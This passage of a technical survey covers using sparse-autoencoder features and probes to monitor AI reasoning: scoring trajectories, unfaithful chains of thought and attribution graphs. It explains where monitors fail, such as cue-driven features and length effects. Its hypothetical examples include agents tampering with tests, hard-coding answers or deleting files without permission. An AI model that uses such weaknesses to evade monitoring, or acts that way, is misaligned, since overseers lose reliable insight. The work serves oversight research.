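
### Features that seemed to track reasoning

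A developer who wants to watch how a model reasons might look for features that fire when it expresses doubt about a result, tries another approach or checks its work. Galichin and colleagues looked for such features in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. Their SAE had 65,536 features and read the output of layer 19.

They started from ten words that are much more common in R1's reasoning than in ordinary written solutions. Words of this kind include "perhaps" for uncertainty, "however" for reflection and "alternatively" for exploration. They then gave each feature a ReasonScore:

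ReasonScore = p · H^0.7 − q

The share p is the feature's average value near the ten words, from two tokens before to three after, divided by the sum of these averages over all features. The share q is the same calculation for the rest of the text. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one of them to 1 if it responds to all equally. A feature with p = 0.4% and q = 0.1% scores 0.3% if H is 1. If it responds equally to only two of the words, H is 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.07%.

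The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model by adding a feature's decoder direction to the activations, at twice the feature's maximum value. The table shows three of the results on two mathematics tests, scored by the majority of four answers to each problem.

| Feature amplified | MATH-500 score | Average tokens | AIME 2024 score | Average tokens |
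|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 3,900 | 53.3% | 12,400 |
| 4395 | 95.4% | 4,100 | 56.7% | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 94.0% | 4,700 | 56.7% | 14,100 |
| 61104 | 95.0% | 3,600 | 66.7% | 12,000 |

The paper's summary reports a gain of 2.2 percentage points on MATH-500 and reasoning traces that were 20.5% longer, but these figures come from different features, 4395 and 16778. Feature 61104 improved both scores while making the traces slightly shorter, so better answers don't always come with longer reasoning.

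The gains are also less certain than they look, because Galichin and colleagues used MATH-500 both to choose the features and in the final evaluation. They tried all 46 features on it and kept the nine that improved the score most, plus one that shortened the traces. A 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 is 11 problems, and the largest gain on AIME is four of the 30 problems.

Their comparison of models is more persuasive. They trained an SAE on the original Llama model and ordinary text, then continued training it on different combinations of model and text. None of the 46 features had a close match in the initial SAE, and only 4% had one after further training on the original model and reasoning text. When the further training used both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% had one. If these features only detected words, an SAE for the original model should have learned more of them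 from the same text. However, the test counts a feature as present only if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a feature in the other SAE, so it could miss a feature whose direction changed when Llama was trained to reason.

### Moving features from one run to another

Chen, Plaat and van Stein took a different approach, using grade-school mathematics problems and two Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They ran each problem once with a prompt that encouraged a chain of thought and once with the question alone. They then copied some of the feature values from the chain-of-thought run into the direct-answer run, decoded them back into an activation, and let the model continue. This is called activation patching. The measure was the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

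Δ log P = log P(answer, patched) − log P(answer, unpatched)

An increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability would make that answer about 2.7 times as likely. Patching 20 features consistently raised the answer's probability in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one.

However, this doesn't identify features for reasoning. The chain-of-thought prompt included three worked examples and the direct prompt had none, so the patched features might have carried information about the examples' format. The researchers also patched only the last token of the prompt, at layer 2, before the model had written any reasoning.

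In their control experiment on the larger model, randomly chosen features often raised the probability more than the features that differed most between the two runs. The researchers conclude that the useful information is spread across many moderately active features. If so, a monitor that watches only the top features in a contrastive ranking could miss most of that information.

### Testing reasoning features by trying to fool them

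Ma and colleagues set out to disprove claims about reasoning features. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- **Specificity:** It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- **No spurious triggers:** It stays silent on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- **Invariance:** It keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words but preserves its logic.

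They tested 22 configurations that differed in model, layer, source of reasoning text and selection measure. The six models had between 2 and 12 billion parameters and included the R1-trained Llama, for which they used Galichin and colleagues' SAE. For each configuration, they compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 ordinary texts, mostly from the web, and selected up to 100 features that differed most between the two sets. The average d in the main configurations was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the candidate features separated the two kinds of text.

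The next test was token injection. For each feature, the researchers found the tokens on which it had its highest average values and inserted three of them into ordinary 64-token passages. They also inserted short phrases, or tokens with some of their usual context. They calculated d between 500 passages with insertions and 500 without, and classified the feature by the largest effect.

| Effect of insertion | Cohen's d | Share of features in the 14 main configurations |
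|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23% to 66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6% to 16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14% to 25% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 10% to 55% |

Inserting a few words had at least a small effect on 45% to 90% of the features, which is the range given in the paper's abstract. The effect was medium or large for 29% to 75%. Effects were much weaker in the two older Gemma 2 models, where at most 8% of the features showed a large effect.

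Averages can also exaggerate how well the insertions imitated reasoning. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the features' median value was 26 on ordinary text, 69 after insertion and 144 on reasoning, so the typical value after insertion was less than half that on reasoning. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, which make the imitation look almost perfect.

For the features that insertion barely affected, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to find counterexamples. It read a feature's strongest examples, proposed what the feature detected, and wrote ordinary text containing that pattern. It also paraphrased the reasoning examples to remove the pattern. An ordinary text counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning examples, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts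 of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had found three false positives and three false negatives.

One feature fired on reasoning such as "First, I should consider" and "Initially, I need to examine". It also fired strongly on a description of someone stocking a break room with coffee, because the text used "I", "first", "next" and words like "effectively". It did not fire on a paraphrased solution to a subtraction problem about stickers. Another feature seemed to detect splitting a task into separate parts, and fired on instructions for packing fragile china.

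None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations met all three criteria, and neither did another 117 in three other models. This is strong evidence that a contrastive ranking doesn't establish what a feature means.

The result doesn't show that models lack reasoning features. Gemini had up to 50 attempts to produce each kind of counterexample, and few features of any kind would pass that test. Gemini also helped decide the final classification. Some of the counterexamples are debatable. A text that plans how to pack china does involve a kind of reasoning, and a paraphrase that removes "I need to work out" may remove some of the planning. The 64-token limit may also have favoured features that respond to stock openings over those that respond to later steps in a long trace.

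Ma and colleagues selected features by Cohen's d rather than ReasonScore, so they didn't directly test Galichin and colleagues' 46 features. When they steered three of their own features in Gemma 3 12B, none improved the model's score on either of two benchmarks, and one reduced its score on graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. This result doesn't refute the earlier gains, because it covers only three features in a different model, but it makes steering results harder to treat as evidence that a feature represents reasoning.

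### Why sparsity favours cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might learn cues more easily than reasoning. They model an activation during reasoning as:

h = a·v + b·g

The direction v stands for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over n directions perpendicular to v and to each other. The dictionary has a feature for v and one for each of the n directions, so without a sparsity penalty it would reconstruct h exactly.

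The cue is concentrated in one feature, so it mostly survives L1's shrinkage and cut-off, which are both λ/2. The varying part is divided among n features, each with a typical strength of b/√n, so as n grows, more of them fall below the cut-off. The theorem puts an upper limit on the share of the varying part's squared length that remains:

share ≤ √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

The number u is the cut-off divided by the typical strength of one feature. With b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.25:

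| Directions (n) | Typical strength in each | u | Theorem's upper limit | Exact value in this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 0.083 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A cue with strength 1 falls to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared length, whatever n is. An SAE could therefore separate reasoning from other text well while discarding nearly all the variation between pieces of reasoning.

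The sparsity penalty removes most of the signal even though the dictionary here, unlike in absorption, already contains all the right directions. The researchers prove a similar result for TopK. With ten active features and 1,000 directions, for example, at most 17% of the varying part survives.

The theorem describes an idealised decoder, not how an SAE trains. It assumes that the varying part of reasoning spreads evenly over many directions, which nobody has established. If models reuse a few directions for common steps such as backtracking, an SAE could learn a feature for each. The proofs also don't cover JumpReLU, which most dictionaries in the experiments use, although its threshold should discard many weak signals in the same way. Ma and colleagues call the theory motivational, and they don't rule out that many features together encode reasoning.

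### What a cue is worth to a monitor

A feature can fail all of these tests and still be useful. If an agent reliably writes "wait" before it abandons a plan, a feature for "wait" will find those points, and a person can then read those steps. But a simple text search could do the same with much less computation. A feature that detects such cues is more useful if it responds to many ways of expressing the same thing, such as the first-person planning phrases that several of Ma and colleagues' features detected.

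The main weakness of such a feature is that it depends on the model continuing to write the cue. The case for reading activations is strongest when a model puts little of its reasoning into words, which is also when a feature that responds to words would not activate. An agent might also activate the feature just by reading a web page that contains the cue.

Developers can use the same tests on a monitor. To check a feature that supposedly detects tampering with tests, they could insert "skip", "delete" and "assert" into harmless coding logs. The more often the feature fires on these logs, the more false alarms it would cause. They could also have a language model rewrite the agent's comments and reasoning in known cases of tampering, without changing what the agent does. If the feature stops firing, it would miss tampering when the agent changed its style. The feature doesn't have to pass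 every test an adversary could devise, but it should do clearly better than a list of keywords.

### Features for transgressive actions

Even a feature that tracks the right concept may not indicate what the model will do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that features for transgressive actions have a "dual role", and that amplifying one often suppressed the action it was tied to.

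If the feature represented an intention to misbehave, we would expect the opposite. It plausibly represents that an action is forbidden, which can lead the model not to take it. Suppose an agent considers deleting a colleague's files, recognises that it lacks permission, and asks first. The feature might be as active in this agent as in one that deletes the files without asking. A monitor that treated high values as evidence of bad intent would then flag the careful agent too, and might miss an agent that deleted the files without representing the deletion as forbidden.

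The harmless examples a developer uses to choose features should include cases in which the model considered a forbidden action and declined it. If a feature fires equally when the model takes the action and when it declines, it can still show where the question of permission came up, but the monitor has to check what the model did next. Steering needs a separate test, because suppressing the feature to make the model safer could remove the signal that led it to decline.

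## Scoring a whole reasoning trajectory

A long trajectory produces far more feature values than anyone can read. With 10,000 tokens and an L0 of 100, a single layer produces a million nonzero values. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a set of short research notes, reports that many of these values concern syntax or word choice. Watching only fifty chosen features helps, but each still has 10,000 values, and the monitor needs a single score to compare with a threshold.

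### Maximum, mean and last token

Pooling reduces the values of a feature across many tokens to one value. The simplest rules take the maximum, the mean or the value at the last token, and they can disagree even on a text of six tokens:

| Feature values | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 4, 0.5, 0 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum ranks the first text as more suspicious, while the mean ranks the second one higher.

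The maximum suits misbehaviour that takes only a few tokens, such as typing in an expected answer or deleting a test. The mean suits a state that lasts, such as a belief that the task is a test, or a hostile persona that weakly affects a whole answer. The last token is a reasonable choice only where the model has to bring the relevant information together, such as at the end of a question, just before it answers. At the end of a long chain of thought, the last token may be a full stop that carries little information about the earlier reasoning.

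*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) compared the three rules on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It used probes on raw activations, not SAE features, to predict from the prompt and chain of thought whether the final response would be harmful. Across 28 combinations of model and training data, the average AUROC was 0.925 with the maximum, 0.913 with the mean and 0.720 with the last token. The last-token probability changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on which token was used.

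The difference between the maximum and the mean is too small to show which is better. With one kind of training data, the mean scored 0.953 on Gemma 4 12B and the maximum scored 0.862. The probes also take the maximum of each entry of a learned vector and then classify the result, which is more flexible than taking the maximum of a single feature.

### How length distorts a score

Even with a high threshold, the maximum causes more false alarms in longer trajectories, just as frequently firing features do. If each harmless token independently has a one in 100,000 chance of passing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is:

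| Tokens in the trajectory | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

Features tend to fire on several tokens in a row, so the real figures would differ. But a threshold that works on short chats will still raise too many alarms on long agent logs, so the developer can set a separate threshold for each range of trajectory lengths.

The mean has the opposite problem, because a long trajectory dilutes a short burst. The burst in the first example adds up to 4.5, which gives a mean of 0.75 over six tokens but 0.00045 over 10,000. A running mean also responds less as the text grows. After 10,000 tokens at zero, a hundred tokens at 4 raise it only to about 0.04. One compromise is to average over short windows, each about as long as the behaviour is expected to last, and take the highest average. This reduces the dilution, though a longer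 trajectory still has more windows and so more chances of a high score.

Length can also make a monitor look better than it is. If models write more when they are about to get a problem wrong, any score that grows with length will predict errors. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) predicts wrong final answers from the number of tokens and the way activations change during reasoning. In one comparison, this method had an F1 (which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, with 1 being perfect) of 0.46 to 0.53, while the token count alone had 0.46 to 0.58. The paper also reports that even without length, the activations predict errors better than the model's output probabilities do, so length isn't the only useful signal. Any test of a trajectory monitor should still include the token count as a baseline.

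### Features for a step of reasoning

Pooling can only combine features that a per-token SAE has learned, and many of those respond to single words. Several groups have instead tried to train SAEs on units closer to a reasoning step.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, split a model's solutions into steps at line breaks and kept only the activation at each break. They trained a small SAE of 2,048 features on these activations. The training activations came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek R1, as it worked through 500 mathematics problems. GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection (checking an earlier step), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or neither. The features most active on reflection and backtracking pointed in similar directions, while those for other steps were more scattered.

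The researchers averaged the features specific to reflection into one direction and steered the model along it. On AIME 2025 mathematics problems, the model averaged 90.5 reflection steps without steering, 58.6 with the strongest suppression and 166.9 with the strongest amplification. Steering along the same direction also worked on science and logic questions that the SAE had not seen in training.

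They then searched for features that made the model's next-token predictions more certain. Steering with these features cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while the model solved one fewer problem out of 30. Fewer steps began with "Wait" or "Alternatively". This suggests that the SAE found, without anyone specifying them in advance, directions that control how much the model rechecks its work. However, the study doesn't report how accurately any feature detects reflection in a new trace, so it is stronger evidence for steering than for monitoring. It also reads only the line break, which amounts to last-token pooling within each step.

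Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, try to isolate what a step adds to the text before it. Their method works as follows:

1. An encoder, which is itself a small language model, reads the question, the earlier steps and the current step. Its final activation becomes a vector h.
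2. A further layer turns h into sparse feature values, f = ReLU(W·h + b).
3. A decoder, also a language model, receives the question, the earlier steps and f, and has to write out the current step.

The loss is:

L = −(average log-probability of the step's tokens) + λ · (sum of the feature values)

Training adjusts λ continually to keep the sum near a target of 10. Suppose a problem mentions 3 boxes of 12 eggs and the next step is "3 × 12 = 36". The decoder already has access to both numbers, so the features only have to convey that the step multiplies them. Repeating the numbers would raise the penalty without helping the decoder write the step.

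To test this separation, the researchers decoded a step's features after a different context. Three language models rated how independent the resulting text was of the original context, and gave average scores of 4.91 to 4.99 out of 5.

Yang and colleagues then trained small neural classifiers on the features to predict whether a step was correct and whether it followed logically from the earlier ones. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and on the harder MATH-500.

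| Input to the classifier | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, MATH-500 | Logical, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% |
| Per-token SAE, last token of the step | 72.4% | 86.8% | 60.6% |
| Per-token SAE, combined by a transformer | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% |
| Step-level SAE, based on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% |
| Step-level SAE, based on Llama-3.2-1B | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% |

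The step-level features judge logic clearly better than the per-token features, and judge correctness somewhat better on the easy problems. On MATH-500, the per-token features judge correctness slightly better, but the labels there came from GPT-4o-mini, which makes mistakes. The step-level features show much larger gains on properties such as step length, which they predict to within about 2 tokens instead of 26 or more on GSM8K. These gains are less impressive because the decoder needs that information to rewrite the step.

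The researchers conclude that language models partly know whether a step is correct while they generate it. This doesn't follow from the experiment, because the encoder reads the step after it is complete. The encoder is also a separately trained model, so its features don't come from the activations of the model being monitored. The researchers use the Qwen-based version to score solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model, which is convenient but means the method monitors only text. If a model leaves part of its reasoning unwritten, a step-level SAE of this kind can't encode that part.

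### Features for a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, use a longer unit, one turn of a conversation. They average the activations of all n tokens in the turn and train an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the result:

x̄ = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) / n

A turn then has about 128 active features in total, however long it is. Word-level details vary from token to token and mostly average out, while topic or tone affects many tokens and so remains.

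An existing per-token SAE is unsuitable for averaged activations, because they look unlike the activations it has learned to reconstruct. Its error, as a share of the average squared length, was 0.162 on single tokens but 0.355 on turn averages, compared with 0.097 for the SAE trained on averages. Averaging before the ReLU can also erase a short burst of feature activity. If a feature has pre-activations of −1, −1, −1, 4, −1 and −1, applying the ReLU to each token and then averaging gives 0.67. Averaging first gives −0.17, which the ReLU turns into 0.

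Der and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and about 1.58 million turns from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They ran two tests on 2,000 new turns, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the text descriptions of each turn's active features. In the first, Sonnet had to pick the right turn out of ten. In the second, it saw a structured summary of the turn and chose which of two feature lists described the turn more completely. The last column gives the share of these comparisons that each list won, averaged over its opponents.

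| Features | Right turn out of ten | More complete description |
|---|---|---|
| Per token, pooled by maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per token, pooled by sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |

Sonnet preferred the turn-averaged features to the maximum-pooled ones in 79.7% of direct comparisons. In a shorter account, Anthropic reports a 77% preference for turn-averaged over per-token features and asks readers to treat the results as preliminary. A nested SAE that learned turn-level and token-level features together did worse than all three on both tests.

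These results fit the way each method works. Maximum pooling keeps rare words, which identify a text well but describe little of its character. In one example, a chatbot claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The per-token features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while two of the turn-averaged ones concerned incorrect answers. A feature for confident errors would help a monitor, but the researchers picked this example by hand. Neither test measured how well any feature detects errors or misbehaviour across many turns.

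Averaging also hides short events. If an agent deletes a test in ten tokens of a 2,000-token turn, those tokens contribute 0.5% of the average. Turn-averaged features therefore seem better for sorting and describing long logs, or detecting persistent traits, than for catching a single bad command. The same training works on spans of any length, not just whole turns. In a few examples, the features still gave sensible descriptions of documents of about 30,000 tokens, roughly 150 times the average length in training.

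Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the token as the unit but train some of the features to have similar values on neighbouring tokens. This should make those features capture meaning more than syntax. However, Der and colleagues point out that concept features often fire at scattered positions instead of staying active from one token to the next.

### The course of a signal over time

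The maximum and mean of a feature's values don't depend on their order, so they can be the same for two quite different trajectories. Suppose a feature for forbidden actions has the values 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 over six steps of one agent's work and 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 over six steps of another's. Both have a maximum of 3 and a mean of 1.5. The first agent may have considered a forbidden action and dropped it, while the second may have just arrived at one.

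Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried to use this kind of information with their probes. At each token t, they take the highest value so far of each entry of the learned vector:

m_t = max(z_1, z_2, …, z_t)

The probe turns m_t into a probability of harm, which can fall as well as rise because some entries are evidence against harm. The researchers describe the curve of probabilities across tokens with measures such as its slope, its average in each third of the reasoning, how often it crosses its own mean, and its last value divided by its peak. A second classifier makes the final prediction from these measures.

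The second classifier helped most when the original probe was weak. The probe's AUROC was below 0.70 in 34 of 112 combinations of training data, test data and model, and in those the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. It added little where the probe already worked well. Some of the gains can be explained by reversing the probe's scores, which a classifier with new labels can learn to do. On one set of harmful requests, the probe for Gemma 4 12B had an AUROC of 0.307, well below chance, and a second classifier trained on similar requests reached 0.933. Reversing the probe's scores alone would have given 0.693.

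The study also looked at cases where the chain of thought appeared safe but the response was harmful, or the reverse. In these cases, the original probe and the second classifier each caught only about 40% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Predicting wrong answers to mathematics problems was harder. Within MATH, the curve raised AUROC by an average of 0.063 on types of problem that the classifier was not trained on. For the five Qwen and Llama models, it gave no gain when the classifier was trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, or the reverse. The predictions were also nearly as good after 5% of the reasoning as at the end. They should improve when a mistake occurs if the classifier is detecting mistakes as the model makes them. The classifier may instead mostly recognise problems that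 are difficult for the model. For harmful responses, by contrast, accuracy rose steadily as the classifier received more of the reasoning.

A developer could calculate the same measures for an SAE feature, but the study didn't test this. A probe gives a probability at every token, whereas a feature is zero on most tokens, so the feature's slope or the number of times it crosses its mean may be mostly noise. Measures such as when a feature last fired, or which of two features fired first, would probably suit a sparse signal better.

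### Scoring while the model writes

A score that needs the finished trajectory comes too late to stop an agent from running a harmful command. During generation, a monitor can update a running maximum or mean at each token, but a turn-averaged SAE has to wait until the end of the span. Checking a running score at every token gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm, so the developer should set the threshold using complete harmless trajectories.

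The easiest way to get labelled activations for training is to have the model read finished texts. Engineers call this phase prefill and the generation phase decode. The model computes activations the same way in both phases, since each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, but the text a model writes may differ from the texts in the training set.

Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, tested whether an SAE-based monitor survives this change. Their monitor labels each token of a response with one of seven business topics, such as legal, financial or healthcare. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 10,000 conversations with the topics marked, of which 7,000 were for training. Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters read them, and Gemma Scope 2 SAEs decomposed the residual stream at the last ten layers. From the 16,384 features at each layer, the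 researchers kept 150, using one of four rules:

- **Summation:** the features with the highest total value on the training texts, without using the topic labels.
- **F-statistic:** the features whose average values differ most between topics, relative to their variation within each topic.
- **Group lasso:** the features that a sparse linear classifier relies on to tell the topics apart.
- **Dynamic:** the 150 strongest features on each token, which change from token to token.

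A small network then predicted the topic at each token from these values and those at earlier tokens. The researchers compared a recurrent network, which carries a summary forward from token to token, with a convolutional network that uses the last 379 tokens and a transformer that uses all tokens so far. They also trained each network on the raw activations without an SAE. The table shows the recurrent network on the larger Gemma model. F1 is the average across topics on new texts written by GPT-5.6 Luna. The next two columns cover Gemma's own responses. "On topic" is the share of tokens that the monitor assigned to a topic the user had asked about, and "all topics found" is the share of responses in which each requested topic got at least a tenth of the tokens.

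| Input | F1 while reading | On topic, generating | All topics found, generating | Network parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 87.4% | 69.4% | 49.5% | 2.1 million |
| F-statistic | 96.4% | 95.3% | 82.2% | 2.1 million |
| Group lasso | 96.3% | 96.7% | 84.1% | 2.1 million |
| Dynamic | 92.4% | 94.2% | 77.2% | 42.5 million |
| Raw activations | 96.3% | 95.3% | 85.8% | 20.7 million |

The monitor seems to transfer to generation quite well when its features are chosen using the labels. Raw activations do just as well, so the SAE isn't necessary for accuracy. The SAE's advantage is a smaller network with named inputs. The monitor also needs only the encoder rows of the chosen features, which have 3.84 million parameters for this Gemma model, compared with 839 million for the ten complete SAEs.

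It is harder to say how much accuracy the monitor loses, because nobody labelled the tokens that Gemma generated. With summation, the recurrent network assigned 96.3% of the tokens in GPT-5.6 Luna's responses to requested topics, and it found all the requested topics in 94.6% of those responses. For Gemma's responses, the figures were 69.4% and 49.5%. Mallagundla and Patel attribute most of the second drop to Gemma, which answers fewer of the questions when a prompt contains many. This is plausible, as the share of responses in which the monitor finds every topic is close to 100% when the prompt asks about one topic and between 34% and 62% when it asks about four. But the monitor also contributes, since choosing the features with the F-statistic raised that share from 49.5% to 82.2% on the larger model.

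The measures are also lenient. A monitor that gave every token the first topic in the prompt would score 100% for staying on topic. The recurrent network and the transformer can both use the prompt, so they might partly repeat the request instead of following the response. To check this, the researchers removed one requested topic from the response but left it in the prompt. On average, the monitors assigned the missing topic to only 1% to 4% of tokens, so this doesn't seem to be a serious problem. The researchers didn't test whether the monitor marks a change of topic at the right token during generation, which matters most for stopping a response in time.

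The network also has no label for "none of these", so it assigned most inserted jokes and small talk to general news. For one version of the monitor, the share of "general news" labels that were correct fell from 84% to 61%. A misbehaviour monitor with a fixed list of categories would have the same trouble with anything outside the list.

Topics are easy to detect because almost every sentence about an invoice contains financial vocabulary. Deception may leave few traces in the words, and a model's activations may differ between reading another model's account of deceiving someone and deceiving someone itself. The result supports training on finished texts as a low-effort starting point, but a developer would still need labelled examples of the model's own behaviour to test the monitor.

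### Predicting wrong and unfaithful reasoning

Some evidence suggests that SAE features can predict wrong reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that combined per-token features beat always giving the most common answer by 16 percentage points when judging whether MATH-500 steps were correct, but by only 4 points on GSM8K. Both tests involved completed steps in mathematics, where a checker that reads the text is a natural alternative.

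*From Stories to Features* (2026) follows longer traces using concept vectors, which are directions for named concepts, at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. The study divided each of the model's reasoning traces on 198 difficult science questions and 500 mathematics problems into 50 equal intervals. Correct and incorrect traces started at similar levels on two measures of uncertainty. The correct ones then stayed less uncertain and shifted sharply towards confidence near the end, while the incorrect ones remained uncertain. These are averages over many traces, so they don't show how many individual errors a monitor would catch. The difference is also clearest at the end, when the model may already have written that it is unsure.

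Detecting unfaithful reasoning is a different task, since an unfaithful explanation can lead to a correct answer. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, show how easily a test can confuse the two. They analysed about 1,300 chains of thought from four models, which people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful:

| Final answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
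|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Incorrect | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Because 69% of the unfaithful cases have wrong answers, predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer is wrong gives an AUROC of about 0.70. None of the automatic measures of faithfulness did significantly better. Among the wrong answers alone, none did detectably better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini, which read each question and response, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the correct answers and 0.68 on the incorrect ones. A feature monitor tested on the combined set could therefore score respectably by detecting when the model is likely to be wrong. To rule this out, a developer has to report results for correct and incorrect answers separately.

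Angdembay and colleagues also trained linear probes on two of the models. The probes could detect unfaithfulness in Llama 3.1 8B when the answer was wrong and in Qwen2.5 7B when it was right, but they found no direction that worked in both situations. A single "unfaithfulness feature" therefore seems unlikely, at least in these models.

SAE features come in more directly with Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They had five open models answer questions once directly and once after a chain of thought, and recorded the active features at the answer in each run. They then removed the features active in both runs from the direct run and measured the effect on the answer's probability:

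Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

They interpret a large Δp as a sign of faithfulness, because the concepts behind the explained answer also drive the direct one. Removing the shared features usually had a much larger effect than removing the same number of random features that were active in only one run. But high overlap between the two runs hardly predicted the size of the effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median Δp, against the 50% expected by chance. The same features being active in both runs is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

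In a case study, some features that affected the answer represented concepts the chain of thought never mentioned, the kind of information a feature monitor is supposed to add. However, the method reads only the answer position and covers only questions on which both runs gave the same answer. The researchers also define faithfulness through Δp itself, without checking it against human labels. None of these studies shows that SAE or transcoder features recorded across a trajectory can identify unfaithful reasoning in new cases.

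Building such a test requires realistic examples. Angdembay and colleagues created examples by instructing models to give the answer first and then justify it, but probes trained on them failed to detect the unfaithful reasoning that people had labelled. Probes trained on cases where a hint changed the model's answer and the model didn't mention the hint did transfer in some settings. Features chosen from instructed examples could fail in the same way, because a model that is told to rationalise may be in a different state from one that rationalises unprompted. Ma and colleagues found that stock phrases activate many apparent reasoning features, so pooling such a feature over 10,000 tokens may just measure how often the model uses the phrase.

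## Tracing what produced a reasoning step

A monitor's score can point an investigator to a suspicious step, and the feature stream shows which features were active there. But with a few hundred features active on a single token, many explanations for the step remain plausible. An attribution graph narrows them down. Its nodes include the features active on one text, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next token.

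### Building the graph

The usual procedure comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who extended the transcoder method of Dunefsky and colleagues:

1. Replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders. With this change alone, an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as before only about half the time, on texts where the original model was right but not very confident.
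2. Add the errors back. The transcoder's reconstruction error at each token and layer becomes a fixed error term. The altered model now reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but only on this text.
3. Freeze attention. Every attention head keeps the weights over earlier tokens that it had in the original run, and the rescaling before each layer stays fixed too. Each feature's pre-activation is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
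4. Compute the edges between nodes. The nodes are the text's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Change some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The edge from a source feature s to a target t is:

A(s→t) = f_s × w(s→t)

Here f_s is the value of the source feature, and w(s→t) is the sum over all routes from its decoder directions to the target's encoder row. A route that stays on one token is the fixed link between two transcoder features. A route through an attention head also includes the head's attention weight on the source's token, so it varies with the text. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

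### A graph with three nodes

Suppose a coding agent has just written "return" and is about to write "42". A feature for "expected result" has an activation of 3 on an earlier token in a test file. A feature for "typing in the answer" is active on "return" and has a threshold of 1. The third node is the logit of "42", the raw score that the model turns into a probability.

| Edge | Source value | w | Contribution |
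|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result → typing in the answer | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected result → "42" | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Typing in the answer → "42" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The second feature receives an input of 1.5, which is above its threshold, so its value is 1.5. Together the two features add 2.85 to the logit. The direct edge from "expected result" contributes only 0.6 of this, but removing that feature would also turn off "typing in the answer", so the logit would fall by the full 2.85.

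To count such indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering its target. If A is the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other node, over paths of all lengths, is:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

In the example, "typing in the answer" has an influence of 2.25 / 2.85 = 79% on the output. "Expected result" has a total influence of 100%, with 21% direct and 79% through "typing in the answer". The default pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This usually leaves one in ten nodes and about one in 500 edges. A graph for one invented acronym shrank to 55 nodes.

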